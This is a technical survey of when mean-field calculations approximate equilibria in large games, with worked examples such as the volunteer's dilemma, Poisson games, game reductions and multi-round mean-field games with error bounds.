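Suppose action 0 always pays 1/2 and action 1 pays 1/2 − (x − 1/2)², where x is the share of the other players choosing action 1. Everyone choosing action 1 with probability 0.5 is a mean-field solution. If 100 others do this, action 1 pays 0.0025 less than action 0 on average, so a player who does the same would gain 0.00125 by always choosing action 0 instead, as in the entry game. But in the only exact symmetric equilibrium, nobody chooses action 1. The mean-field payoff of action 1 minus that of action 0 touches zero at a share of 0.5 without crossing it, so an error that lowers this difference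 even slightly removes the solution.

### When players see what the others did

The mean-field solution assumes that players respond to an expected share, but they may see some of the actual choices before making their own. Kalai (2002), in *Large Robust Games*, shows that in many large games seeing these choices makes little difference.

In one of his examples, n people each buy one of two computers, I or M. Each person is equally likely to prefer either one, and knows only her own preference. She gets 0.1 for buying her favourite, plus 0.9 times the share of the others who buy the same computer. The game has three equilibria: everyone buys I, everyone buys M, or everyone buys her favourite.

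The last of these is fragile with two people, because if one buys first, the other would rather match that choice than get her favourite. With more people, someone who likes I regrets buying it only if more than 5/9 of the others buy M. The chance of this is about 14% with 100 others and 0.02% with 1,000, so in a large group, knowing the others' choices is very unlikely to change hers.

Kalai's theorem covers games in which a player's payoff depends continuously on how many of the others have each combination of preference and action. Every equilibrium of the simultaneous game remains an approximate equilibrium if players instead move in any order, make announcements or commitments, or revise their choices. The probability that anyone ever has a significant reason to deviate falls exponentially with the number of players, but a player may have a strong reason to deviate after a very unlikely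 run of choices.

The proof builds on a weaker result from Kalai's *Ex-Post Stability in Large Games*, which shows that players in a large game of this type have almost no incentive to change their actions after learning everyone else's preferences and actions.

A player's gain from hindsight is usually much larger than the mean-field error in its expected payoff. In the entry game with 101 firms, an entrant that finds 55 rivals in the market earns 0.2025 and would have earned 0.25 by staying out. Its regret of 0.0475 is 19 times the error in the expected payoff, and a count this far from the mean is common. Regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, while the error in a smooth expected payoff shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

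### Games in which each player has little influence

Mean-field arguments use two properties: payoffs depend only on the count, and no single player matters much. Azrieli and Shmaya (2011), in *Lipschitz Games*, study what the second property can do without the first. Let δ be the most that one player can change another's payoff by switching actions. (They call δ the Lipschitz constant. In an anonymous game whose payoffs have Lipschitz constant L in the share x, δ is at most L/N.)

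They prove that a two-action game with n players has a pure ε-Nash equilibrium whenever

δ ≤ ε/√(8n·ln(4n)).

The proof starts from a mixed Nash equilibrium and has every player draw an action from her strategy. The payoff a player would get from either action depends on the other players' independent draws, each of which can change it by at most δ. This payoff differs from its expected value by r or more with probability at most 2·exp(−r²/(2nδ²)). If δ satisfies the condition, there is a positive probability that all 2n of these payoffs are within ε/2 of their expected values. When they are, no player can gain more than ε by switching, because each player's drawn action has the highest expected payoff.

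If each player's influence is 1/n, the theorem guarantees a pure equilibrium with an error of about 0.69 for 100 players, 0.09 for 10,000 and 0.011 for a million. The error for 100 players is too large to be of much use. McDiarmid's inequality, a sharper bound on the effect of many small independent changes, would halve all three figures.

The condition on δ can't be much weaker. Azrieli and Shmaya construct games in which δ is of order 1/√n and there is no approximate pure equilibrium, even when the allowed error is a fairly large constant. In these games, half the players control the rows of a square grid of lights, and half control the columns. Each player has a switch that reverses every light in her row or column. Row players want their lights on, and column players want theirs off.

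For some starting patterns, whatever the row players do, more than a third of the columns have many more lights on than off, or many more off than on. If the column players then choose near-best replies, most of the lights in those columns are off. But every light that helps a column player hurts a row player, so at least one row player clearly gains by reversing her row. With payoffs between 0 and 1, these games have a δ of at most 30/√n and no pure 1/6-Nash equilibrium.

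Anonymous games need a much weaker condition. With two actions, they always have a pure 4δ-Nash equilibrium, however many players there are. The proof uses the mean-field step, extending the payoffs to fractional counts and finding an equilibrium in which each player responds to the expected count. It then assigns each player one action she was willing to use in that equilibrium, keeping the total count almost the same. Since nobody randomizes after this assignment, the count is no longer random. With 101 players and δ = 0.01, the error is 0.04, compared with about 0.70 under the general theorem.

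### A restaurant that people like busy but not crowded

The mean-field calculation can be inaccurate even when each player has little influence on the others' payoffs. Azrieli and Shmaya give an example in which 2k + 1 residents of a town choose between eating at home and going to its only restaurant. The payoff from going is 1 if the number of others who go is within 0.477·√k of k, and it falls by δ for each person beyond that range until it reaches 0. The payoff from eating at home equals the average payoff from going when everyone else decides by tossing a fair coin, so everyone tossing a coin is an equilibrium.

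Suppose k is a million and δ is 0.01. The payoff from going is 1 if the number of others who go is within 477 of a million, and 0 if it is more than 577 away. When everyone tosses a coin, this number has a standard deviation of about 707, so the expected payoff from going is only about 0.54. The mean-field calculation replaces the number by its average, a million, and so gives a payoff of 1.

One resident can change another's payoff by only 0.01, but doing so changes the share x by just one two-millionth. The payoff therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 20,000 in x, and the bound L/(2√N) is about 7, which is too large to be informative. The bound is useful only if the payoff changes little over the range in which the share typically varies at random. Payoffs that jump at a single count are an extreme violation of this condition.

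Kalai's result on hindsight also fails here. In about 96% of outcomes, some residents could gain more than 1/4 by switching. Either the restaurant is pleasant and those at home should have gone, or it is too full or too empty and those who went should have stayed at home. The game has good pure equilibria, in which the right number of people go to the restaurant, but independent coin tosses rarely produce that number.

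### How hard these equilibria are to find

Azrieli and Shmaya's general proof shows that a pure approximate equilibrium exists but doesn't give an efficient way to find one. Any game can be turned into a game in which players have little influence.

Replacing each of the three traders in the market game with 1,000 copies gives a larger game. Each copy of Ana earns what Ana would earn on average against the copies of Ben and Cleo, and the same goes for the other two. One trader could change another's payoff by up to 0.6 in the original game, but by no more than 0.0006 in the larger one. If 500 copies of each trader go South, nobody gains by switching. This pure equilibrium corresponds to the mixed equilibrium of the original game in which all three traders toss coins.

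*Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* uses this construction to turn Babichenko's lower bound for well-supported equilibria into one for pure equilibria. When ε is below some constant and δ is small enough for Azrieli and Shmaya's theorem to apply, a randomized algorithm needs at least

δ²·2^(c·nδ/ε)

queries for some constant c > 0. If δ is as large as their theorem allows, the exponent grows roughly like √(n/ln n). If δ is 1/n, the exponent is c/ε, which doesn't grow with n at all, so the bound no longer rules out fast algorithms.

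The same paper describes two algorithms that do better. If each player's influence is at most 1/n, an algorithm by Goldberg, Marmolejo Cossío and Wu finds a mixed equilibrium with error slightly above 1/8, using a number of queries that grows like log n. For anonymous games, an algorithm by Goldberg and Turchetta finds a pure 3δ-Nash equilibrium by looking up about n log n payoffs.

Some players may have more influence than others, as large banks do in a financial market. The error bound then depends on Λ, the sum of all the players' individual limits. For Λ of at least 1, the 1/8 result extends to an error slightly above Λ/8, using a number of queries polynomial in n. This improves on the error of 1/2 guaranteed by coin-tossing as long as Λ is below 4.

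A pure equilibrium may be hard to find even when the game has a short description. *PPAD-Complete Pure Approximate Nash Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2022) proves that finding an approximate pure equilibrium is PPAD-complete in polymatrix games where each player has little influence on the others' payoffs. A mean-field calculation is fast because each player's payoff depends on the other players only through the share of them who choose a given action, and small individual influence alone doesn't guarantee this.

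### Social influence and multiple equilibria

Economists often use the mean-field step to study decisions that depend on what other people do, such as whether to leave school early. The standard model comes from Brock and Durlauf's *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* (2001). A player's gain from choosing action 1 instead of action 0 is

2h + 2J(2x − 1) + a random taste.

Here h measures the private advantage of action 1, and J measures how much people want to do what most others do. The random taste follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, and a parameter β measures how similar people's tastes are. (Tastes can be arbitrarily strong, so payoffs in this model aren't confined to the range from 0 to 1.) Each player knows her own taste but not those of the others, and responds to the share x she expects. The expected share is correct if

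x = 1/(1 + e^(−2β(h + J(2x − 1)))).

If βJ is at most 1, private tastes outweigh the wish to conform, and the equation has one solution. If βJ is above 1 and the private advantage is small enough, the equation has three solutions.

Suppose βh = 0.1 and βJ = 1.5. Without social influence, about 55% of people would choose action 1. With it, shares of about 95%, 40% and 10% are all self-consistent. Two towns with identical residents could behave very differently, and in one of them most people would choose the action that is privately less attractive on average. If βh rises above about 0.21, so that more than about 60% of people would choose action 1 without social influence, only the high share remains.

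The social term is linear in x, so using the expected share gives the exact expected payoff for any number of players. The multiple equilibria therefore don't result from the approximation. The equation alone doesn't determine which of the three shares a town will reach. That depends on what its residents expect one another to do.

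## Thresholds and decisive single players

The error bounds for the mean-field calculation assume that payoffs change gradually with the share of players choosing action 1. In some group decisions, payoffs instead jump at a threshold. For example, a motion can pass or fail by one vote, and only one neighbour needs to report a fire. In such cases, a single player's choice can move everyone's payoff from 0 to 1, even in a very large group.

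### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985) analysed a simple game of this kind in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Everyone receives 1 if at least one player volunteers and 0 if nobody does. Each volunteer loses part of this payoff, 0.5 in what follows. Each player would prefer somebody else to volunteer, but would rather volunteer than have nobody do so.

If one particular player volunteers and the rest don't, nobody gains by switching. The volunteer's payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0 if she stopped, and any other player's would fall from 1 to 0.5 if he joined her. If the players have no way to settle who volunteers, the natural benchmark is the symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone volunteers with the same probability p.

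Volunteering pays 0.5 for certain. Not volunteering pays 1 unless all the other n − 1 players also hold back. A player is willing to mix only if the two are equal:

1 − (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.5, so p = 1 − 0.5^(1/(n−1)).

For 100 players, p is about 0.007. The chance that nobody volunteers is (1 − p)^100, or about 0.497, even though any one of them could do the job. Each player's expected payoff is 0.5, the same as she would get by always volunteering.

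| Players | Chance that each volunteers | Expected number of volunteers | Chance that nobody volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.074 | 0.741 | 46.3% |
| 100 | 0.00698 | 0.698 | 49.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.000694 | 0.694 | 49.97% |

Adding players makes it more likely that nobody acts, because each player relies more on the others. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, shows that this is still true when the group picks only one of the volunteers to do the job.

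Real groups seem to do better than the symmetric equilibrium predicts. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments confirm that individuals volunteer less often in larger groups, but typically don't find that larger groups fail more often. The equilibrium may therefore predict behaviour poorly, but it is still the exact answer that an approximation should reproduce.

### Two mean-field versions, both wrong

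Suppose we replace the number of volunteers with their share x, and each player treats x as fixed. Everyone then receives 1 if x is above 0, and nothing if x is 0. Volunteering costs 0.5 and does not change x, so nobody volunteers. If nobody volunteers in the real game, any player could raise her payoff from 0 to 0.5 by volunteering, however many players there are. Having everyone toss a fair coin would be a better approximate equilibrium, since a player could then gain only about 0.25, by never volunteering.

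Now suppose that each player takes her own effect into account, and x is the share of the others who volunteer. If x is 0, volunteering yields 0.5 and holding back yields 0, so everyone volunteers, which makes x 1. If x is above 0, holding back yields 1, so nobody volunteers, which makes x 0. No value of x is consistent with the best replies to it, so this version has no equilibrium.

We could restore an equilibrium by drawing a straight line between the payoffs for zero and one volunteer. A player who holds back would then receive (n − 1)x for x up to 1/(n − 1). At this equilibrium, the expected number of volunteers among the others is 0.5 instead of the exact 0.69. With 100 players, the actual chance that none of the others volunteers is 61%, and a player could gain about 0.105 by always volunteering. Adding players doesn't reduce this error either, because the line gets steeper as n grows.

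All these calculations fail because the expected number of volunteers stays near 0.7 as the number of players grows, while their share goes to zero. Among a million players, going from no volunteers to one changes the share by a millionth but changes everyone's payoff by 1.

### Counting volunteers with a Poisson distribution

To repair the calculation, we keep the number of volunteers random. The exact distribution is the Poisson binomial used for anonymous games, but if each player is unlikely to volunteer, the simpler Poisson distribution is close to it. It depends only on the expected number λ:

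P(k) = e^(−λ)·λ^k / k!

The chance that nobody else volunteers is e^(−λ). Setting this equal to 0.5 gives λ = ln 2, or about 0.693. In the exact equilibrium for 100 players, the expected number of volunteers among the other 99 is 0.691.

| Volunteers among the others | Exact equilibrium | Poisson with mean ln 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.348 | 0.347 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 3 or more | 0.032 | 0.033 |

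If every player volunteers with probability (ln 2)/99, no one can gain more than 0.00001 by deviating.

The Poisson approximation does not require all players to use the same probability. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2020) uses the fact that the total variation distance between such a count and a Poisson distribution with the same mean is at most the largest individual probability. In the volunteer's dilemma, this bound guarantees a distance below 0.007, and the true distance is about 0.002. The approximation fails if any player is very likely to volunteer. For example, if one particular player always volunteers and nobody else does, the expected number of volunteers is 1, and a Poisson distribution with that mean gives a 37% chance that nobody volunteers.

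### Games with a random number of players

The Poisson calculation is exact in a slightly different game, where the number of players follows a Poisson distribution with mean n. Myerson (1998) studies such games in *Population uncertainty and Poisson games*. If each player volunteers with probability p, the number of volunteers is Poisson with mean np.

In a Poisson game, a player has the same beliefs about the number of other players as an outsider has about the number of all players. Leaving herself out lowers her estimate by one, but she is more likely to be playing if the group is large, which raises it. These two effects cancel exactly. The condition for mixing in the volunteer's dilemma is therefore e^(−np) = 0.5, so the expected number of volunteers, np, is ln 2 for every n above ln 2.

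The players also don't know who else is present, so they can't appoint a volunteer. Poisson games require players of the same type to use the same strategy, which rules out the pure equilibria.

Cominetti and colleagues show how Poisson games arise from ordinary games in which each potential player takes part with a small probability. If payoffs are bounded, the equilibria approach those of a Poisson game as these probabilities shrink and the expected number of participants approaches a fixed value. They contrast this limit with one in which more and more drivers each add less and less traffic to a road, so the total traffic stops varying, as in a mean-field calculation. If each driver instead adds a full car but is rarely on the road, the number of cars stays random. Real traffic counts vary in roughly this way, at least when congestion is moderate.

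Group size can matter in a Poisson game even when a mean-field calculation gives the same answer for every n. *Group size as selection device* (De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni, 2026) considers people deciding whether to join an online platform for conversation in a foreign language. Joining gives a payoff of 1 if at least one other person joins and 0 otherwise, while staying out gives 0.6. One person in seven always joins, and one in seven never does.

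The share who join is always at least 1/7, so in a mean-field calculation all the undecided people join too. But a small group may contain no enthusiasts. In the Poisson game, undecided people stay out if the expected group size is below 1.07 and join if it is above 6.4. Between these sizes there are three equilibria, in which they all join, all stay out, or mix. De Sinopoli and colleagues show that if each person has slightly imprecise information about the expected group size, only one equilibrium remains. As the imprecision shrinks to zero, undecided people join when the expected size is above about 2.

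### Majority votes

Suppose that a motion needs a majority, and that a player faces N other voters, where N is even. Her vote decides the outcome only if the others split equally. If each of them votes for the motion with probability 1/2, the chance of this is

C(N, N/2)/2^N ≈ √(2/(πN)) ≈ 0.8/√N,

where C(N, N/2) is the number of ways to choose half the voters. The chance is 8% with 100 others, 0.8% with 10,000 and 0.08% with a million.

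The chance of an equal split falls much faster if the vote isn't expected to be close. If each of the others votes for the motion with probability 0.55, the chance is 4.8% with 100 others but about 10^−24 with 10,000. *Large Poisson games* (Myerson, 2000) derives formulas for these probabilities in elections where the number of voters follows a Poisson distribution.

Whether such small chances matter depends on how strong the player's other reasons are. Suppose the motion is a joint project that pays everyone 1 if a majority contributes, and contributing costs 0.05. A player contributes only if her chance of being decisive is at least 5%. With 101 players, the game has three symmetric equilibria, in which each player contributes with probability 0, about 0.45 or about 0.55. With 1,001 players, the chance of being decisive in symmetric play is at most about 2.5%, so the only symmetric equilibrium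 is the one in which nobody contributes.

A mean-field calculation that ignores a player's own effect on the outcome gives only this last equilibrium, whatever the number of players. It therefore gives the correct symmetric equilibria for the larger group but misses two for the smaller one. If contributing cost 0.001, it would miss two in groups of up to about 640,000 players.

If voting doesn't lower a player's payoff, even a tiny chance of being decisive determines her best vote, whereas she is indifferent in the mean-field calculation. Decisive votes can also matter in large groups if players care about one another. If a player values each other player's benefit as much as her own, her stake grows in proportion to n, while her chance of being decisive in a close vote falls only like 1/√n.

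The 1/√n rule also assumes that players randomize independently. In the project with 101 players, 51 particular players contributing while the rest hold back is an exact equilibrium. Each contributor is then certain to be decisive and would lose 0.95 by stopping. The same is true of a bare majority in a group of any size.

### A smaller game with representative players

Another way to keep some randomness is to replace a large symmetric game with a game between a few players, each representing many others. Analysts use this method mainly when payoffs come from a computer simulation that is too slow to run for every outcome.

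Wellman, Reeves and colleagues (2005), in *Approximate strategic reasoning through hierarchical reduction of large symmetric games*, use hierarchical reduction, which divides the players into equal groups whose members must all choose the same action. When 100 players are reduced to five, each player in the small game chooses for 20 players and receives the payoff one of them would get in the full game.

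The five-player game can be a poor approximation because each of its players decides for 20 people at once. Suppose a project succeeds if at least 20 of 100 people contribute, at a cost of 0.5 each. In the five-player game, any one player can make the project succeed, so it is a volunteer's dilemma in which each player contributes with probability 0.159. In the full game, a contributor's chance of being decisive is at most about 10%, so nobody contributes in the only symmetric equilibrium.

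Deviation-preserving reduction, which Wiedenbeck and Wellman (2012), in *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction*, introduced, avoids this. Each player in the small game chooses only for herself, but treats each of her opponents as a block of many people. If the full game has n players and the small one has m, a player who sees c opponents choose action 1 receives what she would get in the full game if

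c·(n − 1)/(m − 1)

others chose it. To reduce 100 players to four, each opponent stands for 33 people. In the project game, one block of contributors is enough for success and a single extra contributor never is. Nobody contributes in the small game, which is the right answer. More generally, everyone choosing the same action is an equilibrium of the small game exactly when it is an equilibrium of the full one.

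Neither reduction solves the volunteer's dilemma accurately. When they reduce the game to four players, both produce a volunteer's dilemma in which each player volunteers with probability 0.206. If all 100 players used this probability, about 21 would volunteer on average, compared with 0.7 in the symmetric equilibrium of the full game. A player could then gain 0.103 by never volunteering. The mean-field calculation is less accurate, since a player could gain 0.5 by changing strategy.

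When payoffs are smooth, the mean-field calculation can be better than deviation-preserving reduction. Reducing the 101-firm entry game to five players gives its five-firm version, in which firms enter too often. In the full game, a firm could gain about 0.033 by deviating from this solution, more than 25 times what it could gain by deviating from the mean-field solution. The share of entrants varies far more with four opponents deciding independently than with 100.

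### How the reductions performed

Wellman and colleagues warn that in the worst case, an equilibrium of a hierarchically reduced game can be arbitrarily far from equilibrium in the full game. They tested the method on random local-effect games, in which an action's payoff depends on how many players choose it or related actions. In one test, they reduced 15 two-action games from six players to three. In 11 of them, all equilibria were pure and the reduced game had exactly the same ones. In two of the other four, every equilibrium of the full game had a counterpart in the reduced game whose probabilities were within 0.1 of its own.

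Wiedenbeck and Wellman compared the two reductions on local-effect games, congestion games and a simulated credit network. In the congestion games, players get a lower payoff from a facility as more of them use it. In the credit network, agents choose how to lend to one another and some borrowers default. Most games had 12 players and six actions, few enough to compute expected payoffs in the full game. Each test used 250 games.

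They computed an equilibrium of each reduced game and measured how much a player could gain by deviating from it in the full game. Deviation-preserving reduction did better than hierarchical reduction in every type of game, even when hierarchical reduction used somewhat more simulated outcomes. Nearly all the differences were statistically significant. The advantage was also clear in two-action congestion games reduced from 100 players to between two and ten.

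They also measured the Euclidean distance between the equilibrium probabilities of the reduced games and those of the full game. Each reduction in the table requires simulating 126 of the full game's 6,188 outcomes.

| Type of game | Hierarchical, four players | Deviation-preserving, three players |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Local-effect | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| Credit network | 0.860 | 0.690 |

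Two different pure strategies are 1.41 apart on this measure, so both methods were far off in the credit network. With six players in the reduced game, hierarchical reduction came closer there, at 0.467 against 0.564. It sometimes got worse as the reduced game grew, especially when the number of groups didn't divide 12 evenly.

These results support deviation-preserving reduction over hierarchical reduction, but the experiments didn't include a mean-field calculation. Both reductions rely on payoffs that vary smoothly with the number of players choosing each action, so success in these games is weak evidence of success in games with thresholds.

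An analyst who already has the payoffs may not need a reduction. *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs* (Wiedenbeck and Brinkman, 2023) presents faster ways to compute exact expected payoffs in symmetric games. With four actions, its method handled 384 players faster than a standard method handled 12.

### Learning expected payoffs from samples

When simulation is slow, analysts can estimate a game's payoffs from a sample of outcomes instead of shrinking the game. In *A Regression Approach for Modeling Games with Many Symmetric Players*, Wiedenbeck, Yang and Wellman (2018) fit a function that predicts payoffs from the number of players choosing each action. To find an equilibrium, they must average these predictions over the players' random choices.

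Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck (2019), in *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games*, skip the averaging step by training a neural network to predict expected payoffs directly:

1. Draw many mixed strategies at random. For each one, draw an action for every player and simulate the outcome.
2. Train the network to predict the payoff of each action from the mixed strategy. A single simulated payoff may be far from the average, but the network combines information from similar strategies.
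3. Use the network to find candidate equilibria, simulate more outcomes near them, and train it again.

This suits threshold games in one respect. In the volunteer's dilemma, the payoff from holding back jumps from 0 to 1 when one other player volunteers, but its expected value, 1 − (1 − p)^(n−1), is continuous in p. A network that learned this function accurately would lead to the right equilibrium.

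In tests with 100 players, five actions and up to 5,000 simulated outcomes, Sokota and colleagues' method did about as well as the earlier one in congestion games and much better in games with more complicated payoffs. It also found good approximate equilibria with 10,000 players. Sokota and colleagues recommend checking each candidate equilibrium with new simulations. With 1,000 simulations per candidate, the estimated gains from deviating were accurate in congestion games but often too high in the others.

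None of the test games had payoffs like the volunteer's dilemma, where nearly all the change in expected payoff happens in a tiny range of probabilities. With 100 players, the expected payoff from holding back rises from 0 to 0.86 as the probability of volunteering, p, rises from 0 to 0.02. If we sample p uniformly between 0 and 1, only one sample in 50 falls in this range. In the later rounds, Sokota and colleagues drew new strategies at an average distance of about 0.05 from each candidate, seven times the equilibrium probability of volunteering. An analyst would have to sample much more finely near zero, and so would need to suspect beforehand that a single volunteer could be decisive.

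Later work reuses the simulations across related games. The network in *Learning Parameterized Families of Games* (2023) takes a feature of the environment as an extra input, so one network covers a family of games. *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (2025) extends this to games where players have private information.

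## Averages in games played over many rounds

In the games so far, each player chooses once. In many real situations, people choose repeatedly, and earlier choices change the conditions for later ones. During an epidemic, for example, going out today affects whether a person is ill tomorrow, and the number of ill people affects everyone's risk. Models of such games give each player a state, such as healthy or infected, that can change from round to round.

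If each of 30 players has two states and two actions, there are 4^30, or about 10^18, joint situations in a single round. Over ten rounds there are about 4·10^180 possible histories, and a full payoff table would need an entry for each. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2022), in *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games*, call this exponential growth the "curse of many agents".

### The mean-field game

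Lasry and Lions, and independently Huang, Malhamé and Caines, proposed a way around this in 2006 and 2007. Each player responds only to the path of shares, meaning the share of players in each state in every round. Their models used continuous time, but the idea is simpler with separate rounds and finitely many states, as Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, present it. A strategy gives the probability of each action for every round and every state the player might be in. With two states and ten rounds, that is 20 probabilities. A strategy and a path form a mean-field equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

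1. No other strategy earns more against this path.
2. If everyone uses the strategy, the shares follow this path.

One of Guo and Laurière's examples is an epidemic in which people choose each round whether to socialise or keep their distance. Suppose it lasts three rounds and 40% of people start infected. Each infected person recovers after a round with probability 1/2. A healthy person who socialises becomes infected with a probability equal to the share of people infected, and one who keeps her distance stays healthy. Each round of infection lowers a person's payoff by 1, and each round of distancing lowers it by 0.5.

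Nobody keeps their distance in the last round, because being infected afterwards has no effect on payoffs. Nobody does in the second round either, because the infected share x is at most 44%, which keeps the expected loss from socialising below the 0.5 lost by distancing. Someone who catches the disease in the first round expects to lose 1.5 over the next two rounds, while someone who stays healthy expects to lose x. The expected loss from socialising in the first round is therefore 0.4·(1.5 − x), compared with 0.5 for distancing.

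If all healthy people keep their distance, x is 0.2 and socialising has a cost of 0.52, so distancing is optimal. If they all socialise, x is 0.44 and the cost of socialising falls to 0.424, so socialising is optimal. Both are mean-field equilibria, because people who expect to fall ill later anyway have less reason to stay healthy now. In a third equilibrium, about 21% of healthy people socialise, and all healthy people are indifferent between socialising and distancing.

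To find the best strategy against a given path, we work backwards from the last round and compare the two actions in each state. This takes 20 comparisons in a ten-round game with two states, however many players there are. Finding a path that the best strategy reproduces is harder. Guo and Laurière show that one always exists if payoffs and the probabilities of moving between states depend continuously on the shares.

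### How errors grow from round to round

In a finite population of N players, the shares don't follow the predicted path exactly. Suppose there are two states and everyone uses the mean-field strategy. Let e_h be the average distance between the actual and predicted share in round h.

1. In round 0, the players' states are independent draws. The actual share typically differs from its expected value by at most 1/(2√N), as in a one-shot game.
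2. Given the actual share in one round, the players move independently, which adds a new random error of at most 1/(2√N) in the next.
3. The old error also matters, because players' chances of moving depend on the actual share. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the map from one round's share to the next, the old error can grow by a factor of up to L.

Together these steps give

e_(h+1) ≤ L·e_h + 1/(2√N), and so e_h ≤ (1 + L + L² + … + L^h)/(2√N).

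For a fixed number of rounds, the error is still of order 1/√N. But if L is above 1, the factor multiplying 1/√N grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The table lists how many players are enough, under this bound, to keep the error in the share below 0.01.

| Growth factor L | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | about 9,700 | about 10,000 | 10,000 |
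| 1 | 90,000 | about 300,000 | about 1.1 million |
| 2 | about 9.9 million | about 10 billion | about 1.1·10^16 |

If errors double each round, about a third of the numbers in the last row are enough, because independent errors partly cancel. Even so, 20 rounds would require about 450,000 times as many players as there are people on Earth.

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, turn this argument into a bound on what a player can gain by deviating. In their finite game, N players start in independently drawn states. A player's payoff in each round lies between 0 and 1, and it and her next state depend on her own state and action and on the actual shares. Her strategy can depend only on the round and her own state. If everyone uses the mean-field strategy, a player can gain at most a constant times

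H²·(1 − L^H)/((1 − L)·√N)

over H rounds, or a constant times H³/√N if L = 1.

The sum over rounds is one reason for the powers of H. Another is that errors in the shares also change a deviating player's own chances of being in each state, and these changes add up. When L is above 1, L^H dominates, and the explicit constants in the proof grow only like L^H, without the extra factor of H².

If a player's chances of moving between states don't depend on the other players, errors in the shares don't build up over the rounds. Players who follow the mean-field strategy then remain independent of one another, so the share is off by about 1/(2√N) in every round.

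### A game in which the mean-field solution fails

Yardim and colleagues also proved that the exponential growth sometimes occurs. They constructed a game with two actions, A and B, and six states. In even rounds, every player is at either Left or Right and chooses an action. The other four states record her side and action for the following odd round, when she receives her payoff. Everyone then moves to Left or Right at random, and the chance of going Left depends on the share of players who were there before. If the share was 1/2, the chance is 1/2. Otherwise, the chance is eight times as far from 1/2 as the share was, up to the limits of 0 and 1.

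Half the players are expected to start at Left. In the mean-field calculation, exactly half of them stay there for ever. With a million players, the starting share is typically off by about 0.05 percentage points. Without any further random errors, it would then develop as follows:

| Round | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share at Left, mean-field | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
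| Share at Left, a million players | 50.05% | 50.4% | 53.2% | 75.6% | 100% |

Once everyone is on the same side, they stay together, and anyone who uses the mean-field strategy gets a lower payoff than they could. Apart from small terms that make the equilibrium unique, the payoff of A is the share of players on a player's own side divided by the larger of the two shares, and the payoff of B is the other side's share divided by the larger one. When the sides are equal, both actions have the same payoff, and the mean-field strategy is to toss a fair coin. When everyone is on one side, the payoff is almost 1 for A and almost 0 for B. A player who always chose A would then gain about 1/2 every second round, or about H/4 over a long game.

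For every H and N, either N is at least a constant times 2^H, or a player can gain at least a constant times H by deviating. The number of players needed can therefore grow exponentially with H, but the upper and lower bounds give different rates. Because its constants are weak, the proof guarantees a gain with a million players only in games of more than about 115 rounds, although the table suggests that the mean-field path is already badly wrong after six.

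The finite game has a good strategy for which, if everyone uses it, a player's average gain per round from deviating is at most of order (log N)/H. The mean-field calculation does not find it because the game starts exactly at a tipping point. If players started at Left with probability 0.51, the predicted share would go from 51% to 58% to 100%, and the actual shares among a million players would almost certainly follow that path. A modeller can check for this problem by changing the starting shares slightly and seeing whether the path changes a lot.

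### Games without a last round

Many models have no last round. A payoff t rounds ahead counts γ^t times as much as one in the current round, where the discount factor γ is below 1. In a stationary mean-field equilibrium, the shares stay constant, and a strategy that does not depend on the round number is optimal against them.

Yardim and colleagues show that if L is at most 1 for every strategy, a player can gain at most a constant times 1/((1 − γ)³·√N) by deviating. Dividing this bound by the largest possible total payoff, 1/(1 − γ), gives a constant times 100/√N when γ = 0.9.

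Without the condition on L, the error may fall much more slowly as N grows. For any γ between about 0.71 and 1, there are games with six states and two actions in which the gain is at least of order

N^(−log₂(1/γ)).

At the lower end of this range, the rate is the usual 1/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many players. The rate is slower when γ is larger, because deviations have more time to grow before discounting makes them unimportant. Halving the error takes about 96 times as many players if γ is 0.9, and about 6·10^20 times as many if γ is 0.99.

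*Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches* (2026) studies players who guard against errors in their model of the game. It gets a bound of order 1/((1 − γ)²·√N), but assumes that errors grow no faster than (1 + t)/√N after t rounds. Yardim and colleagues derive this kind of growth from the condition that L is at most 1. The newer bound improves the dependence on γ, but its assumption excludes games like the one with Left and Right.

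### Computing a mean-field equilibrium

In a one-shot symmetric game with two actions, binary search finds a mean-field solution in about 20 steps. With many states, the problem can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game. Yardim and colleagues proved that three versions are PPAD-complete:

- For a given strategy, find shares that stay approximately constant. This is hard even though nobody is optimising. The proof turns each node of a generalized circuit into a state and uses the share of players there to store its value.
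- Find an approximate equilibrium of a two-round game in which the other players affect payoffs but not movements between states.
- Do the same when payoffs are linear in the shares. Here the proof works only if the required accuracy is part of the input, so there might still be a fast algorithm for any fixed accuracy.

The proof of the third result replaces each player of a two-player game with many copies, as in the market game with 1,000 copies of each trader. Half the population starts in each role. In the first round, each person picks an action and moves to a state that records it. In the second round, she receives that action's average payoff against the other half. The shares choosing each action in a mean-field equilibrium are then the probabilities in a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

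These results concern games in which the number of states grows with the size of the problem. The mean-field calculation has already removed the number of players, so the difficulty doesn't depend on it.

### Conditions that restore good behaviour

Errors in the shares stay small if players' movements don't depend on one another. Guo and Laurière prove that the mean-field strategy is then an approximate equilibrium for large N, provided payoffs are continuous and deviating players base their actions only on their own state and the round. Their model of people walking through a crowd meets the condition on movement, because crowding makes a place less pleasant but doesn't affect where a person's steps take her. Epidemics don't meet it, and neither does their traffic model, where congestion determines how long a driver stays on a road.

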